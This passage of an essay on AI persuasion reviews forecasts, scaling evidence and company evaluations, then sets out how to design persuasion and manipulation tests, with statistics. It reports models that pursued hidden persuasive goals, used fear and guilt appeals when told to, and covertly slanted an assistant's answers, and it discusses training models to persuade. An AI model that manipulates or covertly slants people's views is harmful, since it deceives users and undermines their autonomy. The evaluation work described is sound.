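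Linch, too, considers superhuman persuasion reasonably likely in the near future, which is consistent with thinking current AI is below professional level. Superhuman here means substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, and doesn't require anything like hypnosis. Clinton and Zhou built alliances over years and chose when to speak and to whom, so Linch's forecast is mostly about abilities that neither advertising experiments nor ten-minute chats measure. After recent reports that AI is speeding up AI research, Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can fully automate that research.

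These views conflict less than they appear to. Simon and Tadepalli mainly describe the share of people who converse, the experiments measure the effect per conversation, and Linch worries about relationships that the five-factor formula doesn't describe well. The main disagreement is about how quickly AI will gain those broader abilities, and the record of advertising provides almost no evidence on that.

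### How much to expect from better models

The evidence on model size suggests gradual gains in persuasiveness. In March 2025, Paul Röttger, Ben Tappin, Kobi Hackenburg and three colleagues published an experiment in which 24 models, ranging from one with 70 million parameters to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, wrote 200-word messages about American policies for nearly 26,000 participants. According to a summary by Bocconi University, where Röttger works, an AI-written message moved opinion by 5.77 points on average, about as much as a human-written one. The researchers estimated that a model with ten times as many parameters as the largest then available might add less than one point.

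Larger models did better mainly because they were more likely to write a coherent message on the right subject. Once the researchers adjusted for this, size made no difference. A model that already writes a sensible 200-word argument nearly every time can't improve much at that task.

Conversations leave more room for improvement. But at the rate found in the large British study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, doubling the average effect would take nearly a million times as much computing power in training. Post-training increases the effect faster, as the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o showed. Extrapolating from model size alone would therefore underestimate progress, and the newer models' lead over campaign ads also suggests this.

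How much this should change a forecast depends on the other factors. If better models tripled the effect of a texting conversation, the central estimate would rise from about 0.002 points to 0.006, still far too small to see in an election result. The effect of slanted voting advice couldn't triple for many voters, because they already follow the advice. Growth in the number of people who ask could matter more. If the share of users asking about a measure rose from 5% to 30%, the central estimate would rise from 0.05 points to 0.3, even if the model's arguments didn't improve.

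Progress could also change the factors themselves. A model that writes a better opening text might double the reply rate, and a more useful assistant will attract more users and earn more of their trust. The scaling studies don't cover these effects or measure how persuasive a model becomes after months with the same person. When new models appear, forecasters should widen their range for long relationships, even if they hardly change their estimate for texts and ads.

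Few experts have made numerical forecasts about AI persuasion. Barnes's three rough probabilities from 2021 remain useful, but they concern capabilities. The specialists Chen and colleagues consulted could not even agree on how much of an ordinary ad's effect persists outside a survey, so confident forecasts about AI companions deserve suspicion. Altman's and Musk's predictions don't specify a date or a measure, so nobody can score them.

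The evidence supports at least a 95% chance that AI texting will shift no statewide vote in the 2028 American elections by as much as a tenth of a percentage point. A slanted AI assistant could plausibly shift the vote on an obscure ballot measure by half a point, though most contests would be safe from a shift that size. Barnes's estimates of 30% are as reasonable a starting point as any for AI companions and trusted advisers, and the small effects of advertising give little reason to lower them.

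A forecasting question could make part of this testable: by the end of 2028, will a preregistered field experiment find that offering people an AI conversation shifts the vote by at least one percentage point, averaged over everyone offered it? By the reasoning above, the answer is probably no for a partisan general election and much less certain for a local ballot measure. If the answer is no, readers could judge how persuasive the conversation was only if the experiment also recorded how many people had one.

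## How to design a persuasion evaluation

Most evaluations of AI persuasion leave out delivery, because every participant receives the message. Some also leave out acceptance, asking people to judge an argument without checking whether it changed anyone's mind. A more useful evaluation would start from a specific danger, measure both delivery and acceptance, and include enough people to give a clear result.

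### What current evaluations measure

The cheapest method is to ask people how persuasive a text seems. In OpenAI's ChangeMyView test, named after the Reddit forum, models write replies to the forum's posts, and contractors rate them against human replies. OpenAI relied mainly on such ratings when it classed its o1 model as a medium persuasion risk. Chen and colleagues (2025) criticised this method, citing research showing that how persuasive a message seems is rarely correlated with how much it changes views. Readers may admire an argument because they already agree with it, and a dull list of facts may move people who would rate it poorly. The ratings could therefore overstate or understate how persuasive a model is.

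In Anthropic's 2024 test, participants rated their support for a claim, such as that colleges should not pay their athletes, read an argument by a person or a model, and then rated their support again. This before-and-after design is a clear improvement, but Chen and colleagues found two problems with the test. People who read the human arguments were much more likely to have taken part more than once. The analysis also compared AI and human arguments across different claims instead of on the same claim, so either side could have looked more persuasive because it had easier claims. And each participant read only one message, so the test could not show what a conversation adds.

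Some tests replace the human participant with a second AI model, which is fast and cheap. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) object that such a test is only as realistic as the simulated user. In their own simulations, the persuading model used manipulative tactics more often than it did with real people. Simulated users also don't quit out of boredom, so these tests provide no evidence about delivery.

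Simulations are better suited to checking whether a model will follow an instruction. Velez and colleagues ran 60 simulated exchanges with each of the two models from their covert experiment on basic income. DeepSeek V3.2 argued its assigned side in 45 of its 60 exchanges, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 53. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asking models to promote things like radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost always refused, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request. Refusal is a useful safeguard, but a model that agrees to persuade someone may still fail to do so.

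For Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India to take part in studies on public policy, investments and dietary supplements. About a third read one-sided information cards. The rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, which was pursuing a hidden goal. The researchers told the model to use tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt in half of these conversations, and not to deceive anyone in the other half.

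In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it didn't. Yet the two versions changed minds about equally often, and both did better than the cards. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effect. Results also varied by subject and country. On supplements, the version told not to deceive was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had, and participants in India responded differently from the others on almost every measure.

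The study has two limitations that a later one could easily fix. Its comparison group also read one-sided material, so the results show what a conversation adds to reading rather than its total effect. The study also recorded whether people moved but not how far, so someone who went from 60 to 61 on a 100-point scale counted the same as someone who went from 60 to 90. The main results are odds ratios, which are hard to turn into a forecast because an odds ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 1% to 2% of people, or from 40% to 57%.

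In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) announced that Google DeepMind was releasing the study's materials so that others could repeat it. She cautioned that behaviour in the lab does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

### How companies and governments treat manipulation

OpenAI's first safety framework listed persuasion as one of four tracked categories of serious risk. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only three, and persuasion is not one of them. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that the downgrade "strikes me as a mistake". An anonymous safety researcher thought it reasonable, and added that persuasion is hard to test before a model is released.

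The subject has since returned to OpenAI's policies through regulation. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets Californian law and the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk categories. The framework sets capability tiers for the other three but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The policy may change again, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, though because of cyber risks.

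OpenAI's case for monitoring is strong when the goal is to measure how often a model's answers reach people. Nobody can know before release how often users will ask a model about a ballot measure, but the company can count those questions in its logs afterwards. It can't tell from the logs what readers would have believed without the model's answer. That requires comparing them with similar people who received a different answer, whether the study is run before or after release.

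Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for manipulation in September 2025, and Google has kept it. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm can reasonably be expected to result. Google calls this level exploratory and gives no figure for "substantially". For Gemini 3 Pro, Google focused on harmful outcomes in a few high-risk areas. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation.

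European rules also define manipulation mainly by its outcome. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. No ethics board would let evaluators cause significant harm in an experiment, so they have to use something milder, such as a made-up supplement or a small bonus payment, and then argue that the result is relevant to serious cases.

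The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, worked with researchers at Oxford to run the experiment Linch discusses, in which AI models competed against expert debaters. Anthropic has published figures on how often Claude's users talk about elections, which is evidence on delivery that outsiders can't collect. An evaluator could combine these two kinds of evidence, but would still have to decide how large an effect is dangerous.

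### Start with the threat

That decision depends on who might use the model, on whom and for what. Different threats require different measurements:

| Threat | Quantity to estimate |
|---|---|
| A campaign texts millions of strangers | Average change among everyone texted |
| A developer slants its assistant's answers about a policy | Average change among all users, and the share who saw a slanted answer |
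| A companion app exploits lonely users | Share of users who suffer a large loss over several months |
| An AI presses officials for access to a system | Chance that at least one official gives in |

The intention-to-treat effect is the right measure for the first two threats, because the persuader cares about the total effect and most people will never have the conversation. An average would be of little use for the last two.

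Before collecting any data, evaluators should also name the smallest effect that would worry them, because without that figure a company can describe almost any result as reassuring. The figure might be one or two percentage points for a close vote, or one user in 10,000 losing their savings for a companion app.

### What to compare the model with

The choice of comparison group determines what the experiment measures.

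| Comparison group | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| Conversation about something unrelated | The total effect of the persuasive conversation |
| One-sided text by the same model, as long as the conversation | What the exchange with the reader adds |
| A real campaign ad | What AI adds to existing methods |
| A skilled person using text | Whether the model outperforms people in that medium |

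The first group serves as a placebo. In the basic income experiment, people in this group talked with a chatbot about their impressions of autumn and answered the same questions as everyone else, so any difference in answers must come from the persuasion. A before-and-after comparison without such a group is weaker, because people sometimes change their answers after thinking about a question twice or guessing what the researcher wants to hear.

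The second group is most often missing. All groups should take part in the same experiment, so that researchers don't have to take an ad's effect from an earlier experiment, as Chen and colleagues had to in their 2026 study. Skilled people may also need a second test by phone, since typing slows them much more than it slows a model.

### Delivery, follow-up and behaviour

Evaluators should count separately how many people received the offer, opened the chat, wrote at least two messages and saw the model argue its side, because a single "participation" figure hides most of what matters about delivery. They should do the same for the comparison group. In the basic income experiment, the ordinary assistant argued the relevant side to about 1% of its users without being told to. On a more popular topic that share could be much higher, and evaluators would have to subtract it.

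Researchers should commit to a follow-up survey regardless of the first results. Velez and colleagues cancelled theirs, so they could not learn how much of the overt effect, which was much larger, would last. Researchers should also recruit more people than the first survey alone requires, because by the follow-up the effect will have shrunk and some participants will have dropped out. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, 3,412 of the 5,198 participants answered again after five weeks.

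An evaluation should measure behaviour that resembles the threat. In Google DeepMind's policy studies, conversations increased people's willingness to sign a petition more than the cards did, but had no clear effect on whether they would donate part of a $3 bonus, so the conclusion depends on which behaviour is measured. Neither is ideal for studying votes. Because ballots are secret, the best available measure is usually the choice people report close to the time of the vote.

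### Looking beyond the average

An average shift can hide a few people who moved a long way. No experiment can observe how each person would have answered without the conversation, but the spread of answers gives some evidence of whether people moved by different amounts. Suppose ratings have an SD of 25 points. If everyone moves by 10, the SD remains 25. If a random fifth move by 50 and the rest don't move, the average shift is still 10, but the shifts have a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × 50², or 400. Adding this to the original variance of 625 gives 1,025, so the SD rises to about 32.

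This check can fail if the people who move a long way started at the bottom of the scale, because their answers end up closer to everyone else's and the SD may even shrink. Evaluators should therefore also compare the groups at each starting level and report how many people ended up at the extremes.

An experiment may be too small to include any cases of a rare harm. If none of 300 participants is harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. When no cases appear, the upper limit is, as a rule, 3 divided by the number of participants. An experiment would need about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects one person in 10,000. For the worst outcomes, a company will learn more from complaints, fraud reports and interviews with heavy users than from any experiment of ordinary size.

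### Whether to make the model more persuasive first

Evaluators can test a model as released, or first try to bring out its full persuasive ability, a step AI developers call elicitation. The choice of prompt alone can change the result. The table shows Chen and colleagues' August 2025 results for two prompts, one that simply told the model to persuade and one that told it to rely on information. The effects are in percentage points and combine both policies.

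| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |

GPT-4.1 comes second with the plain prompt and last with the other. A company that tested it only with the information prompt would have underestimated it by a quarter. (Most of the other differences in the table are small enough to be chance.)

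The wording of the prompt also affects how often an assistant raises the intended topic. With Velez and colleagues' first draft of the covert instruction, the assistant raised basic income in 10 of 80 test conversations. Over two days, they revised the instruction using software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and checks the results. With the final version, the assistant raised the topic in about a quarter of new test conversations, twice as often as with the first draft.

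OpenAI's governance framework treats the result of any one attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and that is the right way to read these figures. How hard evaluators should try depends on the threat:

- If the worry is that a model will influence people without anyone intending it, they should test the released version with no special instructions.
- If customers might misuse the model, they should try the best prompts a customer could write, and record how often the model refuses. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 study, no chatbot ever refused to argue its side, so refusals offered no protection on ordinary political topics.
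- If the persuader could be the developer, a thief who has copied the model, or anyone at all because the model is free to download, they should train it to persuade before testing it.

The last test creates the kind of model it is meant to guard against, so evaluators should limit access to the trained model and delete it afterwards. They should also choose the best prompt or training method with one set of participants and measure its effect with another. The version that scores highest with the first set has usually done so partly by luck, so that score will overstate its effect.

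### How many people an evaluation needs

Researchers can rearrange the formula for t in the section on advertising experiments to find the sample size they need. An expected t of 3, which gives about an 85% chance of a significant result in the usual two-sided test, requires about 18/d² people in each group, where d is the standardised effect.

| Comparison | Standardised effect | People per group |
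|---|---|---|
| Overt conversation against a placebo | 0.36 | 140 |
| The same, after half the effect has faded | 0.18 | 560 |
| Overt conversation against an ad two-thirds as persuasive | 0.12 | 1,250 |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion against none | 0.034 | 15,600 |
| Two weeks of a retailer's display ads against none, measured in sales | 0.0047 | 830,000 |

A few hundred people are enough to show that a chatbot can persuade, which is one reason so many studies have shown it. Comparing a chatbot with an ad takes nine times as many people. Low delivery can increase the required sample even more, because halving the share of people reached halves the effect size d and so quadruples the sample needed.

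The basic income experiment compared 1,154 people with 1,412, far fewer than the table shows are needed. For an outcome with an SD of one, the standard error of a simple comparison would be √(1/1,154 + 1/1,412), or about 0.040. Velez and colleagues achieved 0.018, mainly because they had asked participants about basic income six times before the experiment began. Opinions usually change slowly, so the earlier answers predicted most of the variation in the later ones, which the researchers could then remove.

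If earlier answers explain a share R² of the variation in the outcome, adjusting for them multiplies the standard error by √(1 − R²). Here 0.018 is about 45% of 0.040, which implies an R² of about 0.8. The outcome averaged three standardised answers, so its SD was probably a little under one and the true R² slightly lower. Their earlier trial on social media provides a check, because it had more people (2,922) but did not adjust for earlier answers, and its standard error was 0.037.

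The sample an experiment needs is proportional to 1 − R². For covert persuasion, the requirement falls from 15,600 people per group to about 3,200. A retailer gains much less, because past purchases explain at most 40% of the variation in sales. Its requirement falls only from 830,000 to about 500,000. The noise in opinion experiments is therefore easier to remove than the noise in advertising experiments, and the effects are usually larger in standardised terms.

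It is best to collect the earlier answers days or weeks in advance and to mix them with questions on other subjects. People who gave an opinion five minutes ago may repeat it just to seem consistent, and a survey with six questions about one policy reveals what the study is about.

The choice of outcome measure also matters. When Velez and colleagues turned one question into a yes-or-no vote, the confidence interval for the covert effect ran from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. The three-question scale gave a clearer result from the same people. An evaluation should use such a scale for its main test and keep the yes-or-no question to show what the result would mean in votes.

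### How to report null and significant results

Suppose a company tests a model on 100 people per group, finds no significant effect and announces that there is no evidence the model can persuade. The standard error is 0.14 SD, so even if the estimate is exactly zero, the true effect could be as large as 0.28 SD. That is more than three-quarters of the effect of the overt conversation about basic income. The company should instead report that it can rule out effects above 0.28 SD, so that readers will recognise how weak the assurance is.

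A null result from a larger study can be informative. None of the seven weekly surveys in the basic income experiment found a significant covert effect. Each had more than 2,300 respondents and a standard error of 0.02 SD or less, so even the survey with the highest estimate ruled out effects above roughly 0.06 SD. Whether that limit is reassuring depends on the smallest effect that would matter. An effect of 0.06 SD would change vote share by three percentage points in an evenly split vote.

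Statistically significant results from small studies exaggerate the size of the effect, as they do in advertising research. With 200 people per group, an estimate has to reach about 0.2 SD to be significant. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, any significant estimate in the right direction will be almost six times the true effect or more. About one in six significant results will have the wrong sign, making it look as if the persuasion backfired. Evaluators should therefore register their plans in advance and publish every result.

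### A specimen design

Suppose a regulator worries that an AI company could secretly slant its assistant's answers about an obscure policy. For the test, the regulator chooses a proposal to replace fuel tax with a charge per mile. Few people have firm views on the proposal, it comes up naturally in conversations about cars and bills, and no vote on it is due. The regulator decides that a shift of two percentage points would be serious, which is 0.04 standard deviations in an evenly split vote.

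An independent team runs a survey experiment and a field trial. It recruits participants for both from the assistant's regular users, because the same overt conversation can have a much larger effect on professional survey-takers than on these users. Everyone agrees to take part in a study in which an AI might argue for one side. In the month before the experiments, they answer six questions about road charges hidden among other questions. The team uses a version of the model trained to persuade, since a developer could retrain its own model to do the same.

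The survey experiment has 600 people in each of five groups: a persuasive AI conversation and the four comparison groups described above. Suppose that earlier answers explain 60% of the variation, which is cautious because the basic income data would support a higher figure. If the conversation has an effect of 0.36 SD and the ad 0.24 SD, the expected t is about 10 for the conversation against the placebo and 3.3 against the ad. A month later, perhaps 400 people per group respond. If half of each effect remains, the expected t against the placebo is still 4, but the difference between the conversation and the ad is too small to detect reliably, and the team should say so in its plan.

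The field trial lasts eight weeks and has three groups of 3,500:

| Group | What people get | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| A | The ordinary assistant | The baseline |
| B | An assistant that slants its answers whenever road charges or a related subject comes up | How many people see slanted answers, and the effect on the whole group |
| C | The ordinary assistant, with an invitation to discuss transport policy | How many people choose such a conversation, and the effect on them |

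If 80% of people complete the final survey and earlier answers explain 75% of the variation, the comparison of A and B has a standard error of 0.013 SD. A true effect of 0.04 SD would give an expected t-statistic of 3. If the estimate were zero, the team could rule out shifts above 0.026 SD, or 1.3 percentage points in an evenly split vote.

Group C requires a different approach, because few people will accept the invitation. If 5% do, and a conversation moves them by 0.36 SD, the average for the whole group rises by only 0.018 SD, and the expected t against group A is 1.3. The team therefore waits until someone accepts before randomly assigning that person to a persuasive conversation or a neutral one about transport. About 175 people accept, and comparing the two halves right after their conversations gives an expected t of nearly 5. The canvassers used the same method with their placebo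 script, as did Yahoo with its substitute ads. Multiplying the effect by the 5% acceptance rate gives the effect of offering everyone a persuasive conversation.

Both studies end by giving people the chance to sign a real petition for or against road charges. The team also reports the spread of opinions in each group, and whether users of the slanted assistant noticed the bias or used it less. Afterwards, the team tells everyone in group B what their assistant was doing and gives them a balanced account of the policy.

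Outside researchers would struggle to recruit enough people for this trial. Velez and colleagues sent 4.97 million invitations to get 3,160 people into their experiment, and at that rate, recruiting 10,500 people would take about 16 million invitations. A large AI company could recruit participants from its own users. At the rates Velez and colleagues paid, each participant would earn up to $56 over the eight weeks, for a total cost of up to about $590,000. The company should not control the analysis, though, because it has an interest in the result.

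Together, the two studies can show what limits persuasion. If the survey effect is large but hardly anyone in group B saw a slanted answer, the danger is small for now, but it could grow without any change to the model if more people asked about such policies. If most of group B saw slanted answers and their opinions barely moved, the answers were too brief or too weak to persuade. The company could then repeat the survey experiment with each major new model, since it needs only 3,000 people, and repeat the field trial when its logs show a large change in how often users raise political questions.
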